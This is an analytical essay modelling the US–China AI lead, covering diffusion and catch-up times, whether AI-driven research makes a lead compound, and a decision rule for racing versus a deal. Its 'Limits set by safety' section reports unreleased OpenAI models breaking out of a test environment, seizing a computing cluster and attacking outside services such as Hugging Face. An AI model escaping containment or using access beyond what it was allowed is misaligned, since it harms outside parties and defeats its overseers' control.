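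A follower with more compute can do even better. In the full model, the leader's compute doubles every six months, so a follower with half the leader's compute has what the leader had six months ago and takes six months to repeat the leader's last six months of work. A follower that matches the leader's compute needs only 4.4 months for the same work.

So the leader could have 12 months to spare over one follower and less than five over another with identical test scores. The adviser can't tell the two followers apart without estimating how much of each one's score comes from diffusion.

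### The assumptions behind the 80%

Gan calculated that 80%, which nobody has measured, from a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time. Both come from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a blog post from August 2026. The project puts the American lead at "about 4-8 months" and estimates that China would take about a year to catch up if the United States halted, because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. The post shows no calculation for the one-year estimate, and the project says it spent most of a week brainstorming the post's proposals.

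Gan describes the inputs as illustrative and shows how much the result depends on them. If the catch-up time is 12 months, diffusion supplies 94% of the follower's progress at a four-month lag but only 58% at an eight-month lag.

In November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. This supports the view that diffusion accounts for a large share of that progress, but it doesn't establish a percentage.

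Compute offers another check. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute. In Gan's full model, the follower's own research runs at 13% of the leader's speed, which would take 1.7% of the leader's compute. But China had about a fifth of America's installed compute in 2025, which should give 45% of the speed. Interpolating between Gan's results gives a catch-up time of about seven and a half months at that speed.

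However, many companies share China's chips. *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business news site Huxiu, cites an estimate that one leading American developer has more than 36 times DeepSeek's computing power. That ratio would give DeepSeek 17% of the leader's speed and a catch-up time of about 11 months.

A year is therefore plausible while Chinese developers work separately, but it looks too long if Beijing pools their chips. An American halt would give Beijing a reason and the time to pool them. An adviser planning a long halt should probably count on only eight or nine months.

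### Slowing research or stopping leaks

Halving d raises the catch-up time from 12 months to about 16 in the simple formula. In the full model, the catch-up time rises only to 14.9 months, because the follower's own research keeps speeding up during the extra months.

Gan derives a rule for small changes. Cutting the follower's own research by 10% adds 10% of the lag to the catch-up time, while cutting diffusion by 10% adds 10% of the difference between the catch-up time and the lag. With a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, each cut adds about 0.6 months. But if the true catch-up time is 7.5 months, cutting research still adds 0.6 months and cutting diffusion adds only 0.15. The choice between tighter chip controls and tighter security therefore depends heavily on the catch-up time, which nobody has measured.

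Gan also uses the full model to test a 25% cut in the follower's own research speed, which raises the catch-up time to 13.5 months. Halving diffusion raises it more, but that is a larger cut. Gan doesn't estimate what either would cost, so the comparison doesn't show that security is the better investment.

### When the leader keeps moving

If the leader advances by v each month, the gap changes by v − a − dG. It stops changing when the follower's total progress equals the leader's, which happens at

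*resting gap = (v − a) ÷ d*

If the gap is wider than its resting level, diffusion speeds the follower up until the gap shrinks to that level. If the gap is narrower, diffusion is weaker and the leader pulls away. With d at 0.13, the gap moves halfway to its resting level about every five months.

| Leader's speed (v) | Resting gap in ability | Resting lag in months | Catch-up time if the leader then stops |
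|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 4.5 | 7 months |
| 1 | 6.0 | 6.0 | 12 months |
| 2 | 13.5 | 6.8 | 17 months |

A leader that halves its speed keeps its lead indefinitely in this example, but it loses five of its 12 months of catch-up time. The follower overtakes only if the leader's speed falls below that of the follower's own research, which is 0.2 here. In the full model, the leader can stay ahead by spending as little as 0.86% of its compute on improving its models, compared with 50% at full speed. A leader that close to the limit would have almost no time to react if the follower did better than expected.

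The AI Futures Project argues that slowing down might enlarge the American lead. American companies' security is too weak to stop a determined state, so if the companies race to build much stronger models, China could obtain those models almost immediately. If the companies slow down and improve security first, China will have less to steal and distil. In the simple model, this works only if leakage falls enough. A leader that halves its speed must cut d by about a quarter to keep a six-month lag, and by 63% to keep the same gap in ability. A 63% cut seems very ambitious, given how many leaks come from public answers and departing staff.

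### A constant lag can hide a growing gap

The gap in ability can grow while the lag in months stays constant. The most common error in this debate is to assume that a constant lag means a constant gap. When the leader in the example doubles its speed, the lag settles less than a month above its old level, but the gap settles at more than double its old size.

An official who reports that China is "still seven months behind" may be describing a gap in capability that has more than doubled since 2024. Epoch AI found that after the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the frontier on its Capabilities Index rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. China's lag has averaged seven months since 2023, which was worth 3.5 points at the old pace and is worth about 8 at the new one. Epoch AI describes a gap of that size as similar to the one between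 GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The gap and the lag can move in opposite directions. Six months after the leader in the example doubles its speed, the gap has grown from 6 units to about 10, but the lag has fallen from six months to about five. The follower has more to copy when the gap is wider, so it moves faster through the abilities that the leader acquired at its slower speed. The lag takes another six months to return to its original length. A shrinking lag just after an American acceleration is therefore weak evidence that China is catching up.

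### What the rival forecasts require

Dividing the resting gap by the leader's speed gives the lag at which the follower settles:

*resting lag = (1 − a/v) ÷ d*

Even a follower that does no research of its own settles 1/d months behind the leader, because it keeps copying. If d is 0.13, the lag is about seven and a half months.

| Forecast lag | Monthly diffusion (d) needed if the follower's own research stays at 20% of the leader's speed | Own research needed if d stays at 13% |
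|---|---|---|
| 24 months | 3% | Impossible |
| 12 months | 7% | Impossible |
| 9 months | 9% | Impossible |
| 6 months | 13% | 20% of the leader's speed |
| 1 month | 80% | 87% of the leader's speed |

Anthropic hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months, which depends on tighter chip controls and action against distillation. The company also expects the American compute advantage to compound into better algorithms, which would raise v relative to a. In this model, however, the lag cannot reach 12 months unless diffusion (d) falls, no matter how high v is or how low a is. If the follower's own research stays at 20% of the leader's speed, d must fall by half for a 12-month lag and by three-quarters for a 24-month lag.

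The lag would also take time to grow, and would be about 11 months two years after d halved. For it to reach 12 months by mid-2028, the United States would have needed to cut diffusion by more than half almost as soon as Anthropic published its paper.

The model may understate how much chip controls help, though. Gan treats diffusion as independent of the follower's compute, but a company needs chips to distil a model or use a stolen training method, so chip controls could reduce both a and d. Even so, a lag of 24 months would require the United States to stop most leaks, including those through published research and staff who change jobs. Anthropic's two measures don't directly address either of these routes.

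The nine-month claim comes from Ahmed (2026), who wrote in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* in late November that Chinese models "may fall behind by up to nine months". Ahmed blamed export controls, the state of Chinese chip technology and a crackdown on distillation. The first two would lower a, and the crackdown would lower d. For the lag to settle at nine months, d would have to fall by about a third.

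We can't treat this as a measured change. In September, Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reported a much shorter lag, from a Mozilla study. A lag can grow by at most one month per month, so four months in September couldn't have become nine by November. The two figures must measure the lag differently, or the nine months must be a forecast.

The Artificial Analysis index provides better evidence that the lead has widened recently. Huxiu reports that the gap between the best American and Chinese models grew from 4 points in January to 18 on 8 December. Part of the increase comes from a new version of the index, which gives more weight to private questions and complex tasks for AI agents. But in a little over a month, the gap grew from 12 points to 18, as the best American score rose by 7 points and the best Chinese score by 1. This followed a burst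 of American releases, and a strong Chinese model could reverse some of the increase.

Reports that the gap was closing came mostly in the spring and summer. Stanford's 2.7% and Bloomberg Intelligence's falling percentages can't go into the formula, because they don't translate into months. In July Chow (2026), in *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*, wrote that the lead had "seemingly shrunk from months to weeks" after new models from Moonshot and Alibaba. (Alibaba owns the South China Morning Post, which published the article.)

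Chow's figure of "weeks" fits the formula only under extreme assumptions. For the lag to settle at one month, Chinese developers would have to do research at 87% of the American speed, or diffusion would have to close 80% of the gap every month. The first is very hard to reconcile with China's shortage of chips. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* notes that China's top developers still rely mainly on Nvidia chips. The second would mean that almost every American advance reached China within weeks. More likely, Chow was writing just after a Chinese release, when the lag is shortest.

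Some forecasters expect little change. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* forecast that China would stay three to six months behind. In May The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* contrasted CAISI's finding that the gap was widening with independent measurements that showed it roughly constant. In Gan's terms, the follower always drifts towards a constant lag if a/v and d stay the same, so such a lag needs no special explanation.

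An adviser can separate a trend from the timing of releases by comparing the lag at similar points in the cycle, such as just after each major Chinese release, over at least a year. Real changes of pace seem to be rare. scaling01 counts only one or two in about five years: the arrival of reasoning models in 2024 and, arguably, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025.

### A forecast for the end of 2027

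The quantity 1/d is also roughly the average delay before an American advance reaches China, so the earlier leakage cases can be used to estimate d. The forecasts below start from a six-month lag and assume the leader's speed stays at 1 and the follower's own research stays at 0.2. They exclude theft of model weights.

| Leakage | Average delay | Lag after one year | Catch-up time at that point |
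|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 12 months | 8.3 months | 18 months |
| Middle | 7.5 months | 6.0 months | 12 months |
| High | 3 months | 2.5 months | 5 months |

As of December 2026, the evidence supports a forecast between the low and middle cases. American developers and agencies are working harder to stop distillation, and the United States is adding compute much faster than China. Large deliveries of H200 chips would have the opposite effect by raising *a*. A reasonable forecast is a lag of six to eight months at the end of 2027. The catch-up times in the table are upper estimates because China might pool its chips. The gap in ability will probably grow faster than the lag if American progress continues to accelerate.

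## Testing whether AI-driven research makes a lead compound

The forecast of a six- to eight-month lag at the end of 2027 assumes that the leader's research speed stays the same. Research would speed up if AI systems took over most of it, because each improvement in AI would help produce the next. A lead of the same number of months could then become worth much more.

### The feedback loop

Models of AI progress mostly borrow a growth law that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Applied to AI software, it is

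*growth rate of S = c × R^x × S^(−y)*

S is the software level, meaning how much a developer gets out of each unit of compute, and R is research effort. The exponent x measures how much extra effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers duplicate each other's work. The exponent y measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as software improves, and c sets the overall speed.

The returns parameter r is x ÷ y. When research effort and software both grow at steady rates, the law implies that

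*r = growth rate of software ÷ growth rate of research effort*

so analysts can estimate r from past data. If r is 2, each doubling of cumulative research effort doubles software efficiency twice.

Once AI does the research, effort depends on how many AI researchers the developer can run, which is its compute multiplied by S. If compute is fixed, R rises in proportion to S and the law becomes

*growth rate of S = c × S^(x − y)*

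If r is above 1, x is larger than y and every improvement raises the growth rate. If r is below 1, software keeps improving, but more and more slowly.

### Two developers six months apart

Suppose the follower has the same compute as the leader and follows the same path six months later, without learning anything from it. Let x be 1, and let software improve at first by a factor of 2.7 a year. If t is the number of months since a developer's AI took over its research, the law gives three paths:

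- r = 0.5: *S = 1 + t/12*
- r = 1: *S = e^(t/12)*
- r = 2: *S = 1 ÷ (1 − t/24)²*

The table shows the leader's software level divided by the follower's.

| Months since the leader's AI took over | 0 | 6 | 12 | 18 | 21 | 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r = 0.5 | 1.65 | 1.50 | 1.33 | 1.25 | 1.22 | 1.21 |
| r = 1 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 | 1.65 |
| r = 2 | 1.65 | 1.78 | 2.25 | 4 | 9 | 49 |

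With r at 0.5, the ratio shrinks towards 1. With r at 2, the formula makes software infinitely efficient in month 24, which is the take-off date. Real software would hit physical limits before then, but until it does,

*ratio = ((m + L) ÷ m)^(1 ÷ (x − y))*

where m is the number of months left until the leader's take-off and L is the lag. The ratio therefore grows without bound as m approaches zero, even though the lag is always six months.

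A 49-fold software advantage is probably less overwhelming than it sounds, because ability rises with the logarithm of efficiency in the formula that Ho and colleagues use. At the recent pace of progress, that advantage is worth about 14 months, and the starting ratio of 1.65 is worth just under two months.

Unequal compute makes a much bigger difference. If the follower has half the leader's compute, its AI does research at half the speed and needs 48 months to reach take-off instead of 24. It then takes off 30 months after the leader instead of six. This is the strongest argument for Anthropic's claim that a compute advantage turns into an algorithmic one and then into a durable lead. But it depends on r being above 1 and on the follower learning nothing from the leader.

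### Estimates of r

The best data come from computer chess. Stockfish, a free chess program, has public records of how much each change improved its play and how many tests its developers ran. Epoch AI's *Do the Returns to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?* uses these records to estimate r at 0.83. Its median estimates for four other kinds of software, including computer vision, were above 1, but it gives them less weight because the data were limited. Software seems unusual, since estimates of r for the whole American economy are only about 0.25 to 0.32.

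In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill (2025) got a higher figure for language models by using the number of published papers to measure research effort. They acknowledge that this measure misses ideas from other fields of AI. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, had earlier suggested a range of 1 to 4 for r, and Davidson and Houlden later estimated it at 1.2 in work for the same organisation.

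The newest estimate is by Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, which also collects the earlier ones.

| Estimate | Field | Central r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly the cost of running language models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
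| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |

Four of the five ranges include 1, so these data can't settle whether the loop would sustain itself.

Tadepalli also argues that a single r leaves out an important distinction. Under the standard law, a large enough crowd of weak researchers is equal to one brilliant researcher, which is hard to believe of AI research. Tadepalli's model therefore requires both that AI come to need less compute for the research tasks it can already do (the r of 1.07 in the table) and that it take over new tasks fast enough. If AI only becomes more efficient, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if it only takes over new tasks, a fixed supply of compute has to cover more and more work.

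To estimate the second condition, Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled human takes to do tasks that an AI model completes with a 50% success rate. In Tadepalli's model, each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the remaining human work. This gives a return of 3.45, above the threshold of 1, though with a range of 0.60 to 8.22. Both conditions held in 49% of the simulations. Tadepalli warns that this figure isn't the probability of an intelligence explosion, because the inputs come from noisy historical data.

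The cost of running AI is more likely to be the obstacle, since it had the lower return in 80% of the simulations. It is also the number researchers know least about. One source implies that efficiency more than triples each year, and another implies that it rises by about 9%.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress would sustain itself if each extra point on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index made research at least 15% more productive. Anthropic's engineers reported that Claude had made them four times as productive by the time of Mythos Preview. Claude models had gained 16 points since early 2025, so the return was about 9% a point, below the 15% threshold. The fourfold figure is probably too high, which would make the real return even lower. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and Cunningham and colleagues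 think the return is rising.

### Whether scarce compute stops the loop

Most of these estimates leave out the compute that experiments need. A developer that gained a million AI researchers but no additional chips could not run many more large experiments than before.

Economists often combine two inputs with the formula

*effort = (½ × compute^ρ + ½ × labour^ρ)^(1/ρ)*

where a negative ρ means that neither input can fully replace the other. If compute stays at today's level and labour becomes unlimited, effort can rise by a factor of at most 2^(−1/ρ).

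| ρ | Highest possible gain in research effort |
|---|---|
| −0.1 | 1,024-fold |
| −0.2 | 32-fold |
| −0.5 | 4-fold |
| −1 | 2-fold |

Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* puts the maximum research speed-up at about 30-fold for a ρ of −0.2. A developer working 30 times as fast would do two and a half years of research in a month, so even a loop that eventually stalls could matter a great deal in a race with a six-month lead.

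*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates how well researchers and compute substitute for each other, using data on wages, staff and compute prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. The result depends on whether the estimate accounts for the growth of frontier models. Without that adjustment, the elasticity of substitution is 2.58, because the companies used far more compute per employee as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers. An elasticity above 1 lets the loop continue if r is high enough. But larger frontier models also meant that each realistic experiment needed more compute. Adjusting for this lowers the elasticity to about zero, which means that extra researchers achieve almost nothing without extra experiments.

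The data can't show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and Whitfill and Wu had to assume that every company always spent a third as much compute on research as on training. Epoch AI has since estimated that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. Assuming the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio had stayed constant, but if it changed a lot over the decade, that could undermine both results.

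Ho and Whitfill work out an intermediate case, in which extra labour always helps but by less and less. They estimate that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, so they divide r by three. Their estimate of r for language models then falls from 1.89 to 0.63, which is too low to sustain the loop. The loop would continue only if the uncorrected r were above 3, near the top of their range.

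The history of AI methods offers more direct evidence for a bottleneck. Gundlach and colleagues retrained older models with and without particular innovations, and could account for a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. According to Tadepalli, only a factor of about 2.6 came from improvements that work equally well at any scale, and the rest depended on training bigger models. But developers were scaling up rapidly in those years and had little reason to look for methods that help at a fixed size. The mix of researchers and compute has also changed enormously without progress stalling. That is hard to reconcile with a low limit on how far one can substitute for the other, at least in the simple version of the formula.

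On balance, the evidence favours some bottleneck, though nobody knows how severe it is. A bottleneck wouldn't erase the lead of a country with more chips. If only experiments limit the pace of progress and nothing leaks, the ratio of the two sides' software levels tends towards their compute ratio raised to the power r. With five times the compute and r at 1, the leader would end up with five times the software efficiency. Its software advantage would then stop growing unless its compute advantage grew too.

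### What AI was doing in research by late 2026

In November METR reported that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software, while Tadepalli used 4.3 months. The shorter doubling time would raise the return on taking over new tasks from 3.45 to about 4.1, but it would not change the other, tighter condition.

Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. To get this figure, the company divided its work into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by the staff time it took, and had its own models rate how far AI had automated it. The company published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings.

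Tadepalli's model converts a share like this into a ceiling on the speed-up. If AI did 26% of the tasks instantly and people still did the rest, research would be between 1.35 and 2.2 times as productive, depending on how easily extra work on one task can make up for too little work on another. At 90%, the ceiling would be between 10-fold and several hundredfold. So 26% is a modest contribution, but its rise from almost nothing in six months is much more significant.

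Other signs show companies relying much more on AI. Cunningham and colleagues report that the share of OpenAI's research compute used for internal AI coding grew 100-fold in the six months to July. Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of its staff. Mythos Preview made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for the previous year's models. In another Anthropic experiment, described by the Institute for Progress, the models achieved a 97% improvement on an open problem in AI safety in five to seven days, while two human researchers achieved 23%.

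It is less clear that any of this has made AI itself improve faster. The Institute for Progress notes that Epoch AI's tests showed no recent speed-up as of August, although Anthropic's own tests suggested that its Mythos models had started a steeper trend. METR's shorter doubling time is some evidence of acceleration, but better training methods or more compute could have produced it without much help from AI systems doing research.

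Forecasters interpret this evidence very differently. In November, all the forecasters behind the AI Futures Project's latest update thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless governments or companies deliberately slowed down. Their main evidence was an estimate that AI was already speeding up research at one laboratory. Ege Erdil, who co-wrote the chess estimate, expects a longer wait. In a debate published by podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that month, he gave about a 20% chance of an intelligence explosion producing AI better than any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

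A measured speed-up is better evidence than a forecast, but one laboratory's speed-up could come from the tasks that are easiest to automate. Cunningham and colleagues call such a speed-up a growth spurt. If AI improves only one of two necessary parts of training, the other soon takes up most of the cost. Similarly, code that runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency can double its speed only once.

### From faster research to a lasting lead

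Leaks are the most obvious way for a follower to keep up. In the example with r at 2, suppose every method reaches the follower within three months. One month before the leader's take-off, the leader's software would then be 16 times as good as the follower's, instead of 49 times. That is still a large gap, but the follower would take off three months after the leader instead of six.

The theft of model weights would matter more than it does now if models could do AI research, because the thief could use the stolen model to do that research and would need only enough chips to run it. A leader that expects its lead to compound therefore has more to lose from a single theft.

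Experiments, factories and construction also take time. Ho and Whitfill point out that even an unlimited number of excellent researchers couldn't make unlimited progress in five minutes, because some experiments have to finish before others can start. Outside software, the delays are longer. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) allows for a lag of a few years between an increase in AI research effort and new technology, and expects this lag to delay rapid progress but not prevent it. It also assumes that thinking accounts for about 70% of research effort across the economy, and equipment and materials for the rest. On that assumption, a thousand times as much thinking with the same laboratories would raise research effort about 126-fold.

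Faster AI research may also improve AI mainly at tasks like coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Wider gains, such as those in business, can arrive slowly. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives that Cunningham and colleagues cite, nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

A state could turn an AI lead into military strength much faster where the weapon is software. Anthropic argues that a state could deploy a new ability to find software flaws or coordinate drone swarms within weeks. Its best evidence comes from defence, where the makers of the Firefox browser, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Drones, ships and missiles still have to be built in factories. Anthropic also accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them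 faster across its economy and security services.

### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

Davidson's *Could One Country Outgrow the Rest of the World?*, from Forethought, considers the most extreme outcome, in which one country's economy outgrows the rest of the world combined. Its argument uses the same logic as the software example. If growth keeps accelerating, a country that starts slightly earlier keeps pulling further ahead and can end up with nearly all of the world's output without attacking anyone.

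The United States produces about a quarter of world output. To produce 90%, its economy would have to grow 27-fold relative to the rest of the world's.

| American growth per year, if the rest of the world grows by 3% | Years to reach 90% of world output |
|---|---|
| 13% | 36 |
| 33% | 13 |
| 100% | 5 |

A six-month lead in AI is much shorter than any of these periods. Even if both economies doubled every year, with China following the same path six months later, the delay would make the American economy only 1.4 times as large relative to China's as it would otherwise be. To outgrow a close follower, the leader would need growth that accelerates much further, or some way to keep the follower from taking the same path, most plausibly control of advanced chips. Outgrowing the rest of the world is therefore possible in principle, but a software lead alone wouldn't guarantee it.

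### Limits set by safety

A leader may also decide not to run the loop at full speed. In July 2026, according to the Institute for Progress, several unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI company Hugging Face. A developer that has to check each new model before letting it build the next one will progress more slowly than the formulas predict.

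Such checks would set the leader back most when its lead was growing fastest. Gan's 18-month scenario assumes that three-quarters of the risk of catastrophe comes in the last three months, which is also when the capability gap grows most. In the example with r at 2, a three-month pause in month 18 would cut the leader's advantage from 4 to about 2.3 by the end of the pause, and the follower would take off only three months after the leader. A leader that expects to pause for safety near the end should not plan on the full benefit of compounding.

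### What to watch

| Sign | Would point to compounding | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency of running AI at a fixed standard | Rises clearly faster than research effort | Roughly 2.5-fold a year, against 2.4-fold for research staff |
| Research productivity per point on Epoch AI's index | Above 15% | At most about 9%, probably rising |
| Growth of Epoch AI's index | Speeds up without faster growth in compute | No speed-up by August |
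| Share of research that AI leads | Passes 90%, including the choice of experiments | 26% at Anthropic |
| Compute needed for useful experiments | Falls as AI gets better at choosing them | Unknown |
| The follower's lag | Keeps lengthening for a year or more | Four to eight months on hard tests |

Public signs may come late. In the example with r at 2, if releases were delayed by three months, outsiders would see a four-fold advantage when the real one was already nine-fold. An adviser to the leading government should therefore ask developers for internal figures, especially on algorithmic efficiency and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI.

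For now, an adviser might put the chance of a self-sustaining software loop over the next few years at about one in three. Tadepalli's simulations give a probability near one half, but they leave out compute for experiments, and including it would probably lower the odds. At about one in three, the adviser can't ignore the loop or base a whole strategy on it, and so needs separate forecasts for a lead that compounds and one that doesn't.

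The most useful experiment would be to give research teams randomly assigned amounts of compute and compare what they discover, but this would be expensive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a cheaper option, asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would bring almost as much progress as doubling both, scarce compute is unlikely to stop the loop soon.

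## Comparing the value of holding on with the value of a deal

Whether the leader should keep its lead depends on what it would do with the extra months and how those uses compare with what a deal could bring. Estimates of the lead's size, trend and chance of compounding aren't enough to decide this.

### What a lead can buy

A leader that holds on to its lead can try to reach some decisive level of AI first, slow down to make its systems safer, or put pressure on the follower in negotiations.

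Arriving first requires the smallest lead, in principle only a day. In practice the leader needs longer, because forecasts go wrong and it needs time to use its new systems before the follower has them. Anthropic hopes that American companies will release models in 2028 that China can't match until 2029 or 2030, and that democracies will use the interval to set the rules. That would require a lead of 12 to 24 months, but hard tests in 2026 showed a lead of four to eight months.

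People disagree much more about how long safety work needs. Amodei argued in September that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used it for alignment (making AI systems reliably do what people intend). Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because models were then too weak to show the faults that matter now. If so, a month of delay improves safety more late in the race than early. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, replies that making the risk very small would take many years. No American lead is close to that long, so Lifland thinks a deal with China is probably necessary.

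Nobody has put a number on the bargaining power a lead provides. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, want to extend the American lead both to gain time for managing risks and to increase American leverage in negotiations. These are good reasons to want a lead, but each month the leader pauses for safety work shortens the lead it can bargain with. If the follower needs nine months to catch up and the leader pauses for five, the leader can still arrive first, but by at most four months, and that is the largest head start it can threaten in negotiations.

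Compute offers a partial way round this. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the compute of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast when their models are equally good. The American company could match its rival's pace with less than a third of its own compute and use the rest for safety and security. If Beijing pooled its chips and cut the advantage to 2:1, matching the pace would take half of the American company's compute. Parrack also points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks or months, so a steadier pace may lose less time than it seems to.

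Amodei's proposals would use up the lead a little at a time. Under the September plan, companies would first give outside evaluators access similar to that of employees. Democratic countries would then limit the pace of progress together, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include speed limits on AI that improves itself. A developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Two such waits would use up four to six months of the lead if all other work stopped, and less if it continued. Amodei still rejects a full pause as infeasible and undesirable.

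Ordinary safety rules would give up much less of the lead. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* estimates their cost at 1–2% of the cost of training, which would reduce a tenfold compute advantage to about 9.8-fold. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, objects to slowing down at all. That objection has some force against a long pause, but very little against rules that have such a small effect on the lead.

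### A decision rule

To compare holding on with a deal, an adviser can put rough values on the possible outcomes. All the numbers here are invented. Sole success is worth 100 to the leader, a shared outcome 60, losing to the follower 10 and a catastrophe 0. The risk of catastrophe is 30% in a race and 10% under a deal. If q is the chance that a leader that holds on arrives first, then

*value of holding on = 0.7 × [100q + 10 × (1 − q)] = 7 + 63q*

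*value of a deal = 0.9 × 60 = 54*

The two are equal when q is about 0.75. Below that, the deal is better.

Deals can also fail. Suppose this one has a 30% chance of collapsing, and that by the time it collapses the follower has gained enough to cut q to 0.4. The race that follows is worth 7 + 63 × 0.4, or 32.2. This lowers the value of the deal to 0.7 × 54 + 0.3 × 32.2, or about 47.5, and the threshold to about 0.64.

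The threshold also depends on how dangerous the race is. The next table keeps the risk under a deal at 10%.

| Risk of catastrophe in a race | A deal wins if q is below | The same, with a 30% chance of collapse |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| 30% | 0.75 | 0.64 |
| 40% | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| 50% | Any value | 0.88 |

Even in the first row, where the deal makes nobody safer, a leader with a 55% chance of winning should take a deal that is sure to hold. Barring catastrophe, it gets 60 for certain instead of gambling on getting either 100 or 10.

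The most questionable number is probably the score of zero for catastrophe, which makes human extinction only slightly worse than losing to China. If the leader scores catastrophe below −80, a deal that is certain to last is better than holding on, even when q is 1. With the 30% chance that the deal collapses, the score would have to be below about −160. Two advisers who agree on every fact about the lead can therefore disagree about the deal because they score catastrophe differently.

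A leader has little reason to share if there is no risk of catastrophe and no bargaining. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models a race in which each developer cares only about its distance from its best competitor. A developer opens its model only if it gains more from outside contributors than that competitor gains from the model. Developers that are far behind meet this condition more often, which may help explain why Chinese companies publish more than American ones.

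### How size, trend and compounding move q

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, turn a capability gap into a chance of winning with an S-shaped curve. The same curve works for a lead in months:

*q = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−L/u))*

L is the lead the adviser expects near the finish, and u measures how far surprises could shift it. If u is six months (another invented number), the deal that is sure to hold beats holding on when the lead is shorter than about six and a half months, and the fragile deal does so when the lead is shorter than about three and a half. Doubling u doubles both thresholds, since a lead gives less protection when surprises are large.

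Trend matters because L is the lead at the finish, not today's lead. If the finish were a year away, the earlier leakage forecasts would give these values:

| Leakage | Lead after one year | q | Value of holding on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 8.3 months | 0.80 | 57 |
| Middle | 6.0 months | 0.73 | 53 |
| High | 2.5 months | 0.60 | 45 |

A deal is worth 54 if it is sure to hold and about 47 if it might collapse. With a lead of six to eight months, holding on is worth roughly as much as the secure deal and more than the fragile one. Heavy leakage would make either deal better than holding on.

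Compounding can move q much further. In the earlier example, where r is 2, nothing leaks and the follower has half the leader's compute, the follower takes off 30 months after the leader, so q is above 0.99. But if the follower stole the leader's weights just before take-off and had enough chips to use them, q could drop towards 0.5.

Compounding also leaves less time to check each new model, so it probably raises the risk of a race. This example assumes a one-in-three chance of compounding with q at 0.99, and otherwise uses the middle case from the table. If the risk stays at 30% throughout, holding on is worth about 59. If compounding raises the risk to 45%, holding on is worth just under 54, slightly less than a secure deal. An adviser who counts compounding as an argument for holding on therefore also needs to estimate its effect on safety.

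### Restraint without a deal

So far, holding on has meant racing, but a leader can also restrain itself without sharing anything. Two models from 2026 cover when this restraint benefits the leader.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, model two competing firms and suggest that their results might also apply to the United States and China. Each firm chooses how fast to improve its AI, from zero to a maximum rate. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate that neither firm controls. When the leading firm's AI gets ahead of safety knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end all their profits, and the risk can grow as the gap widens.

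In what Fudenberg and Koh call pacing, the leader races to a chosen distance above the safety level, then pauses until either safety or the follower catches up. The follower races until it draws level with the leader. If safety isn't too far behind, both firms then let safety catch up and advance at its speed.

This arrangement holds only if racing is dangerous enough. Let α be the rate at which a firm's profit grows with its own ability, β the rate at which it shrinks with the rival's, and g the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed. Fudenberg and Koh condense the danger of a race into a single "effective hazard" and find three ranges:

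| Effective hazard | Result |
|---|---|
| Below (1 − g)(α − β) | Only racing is stable |
| Between the two limits | Racing and pacing are both stable |
| Above (1 − g)α | Pacing is stable and all-out racing isn't |

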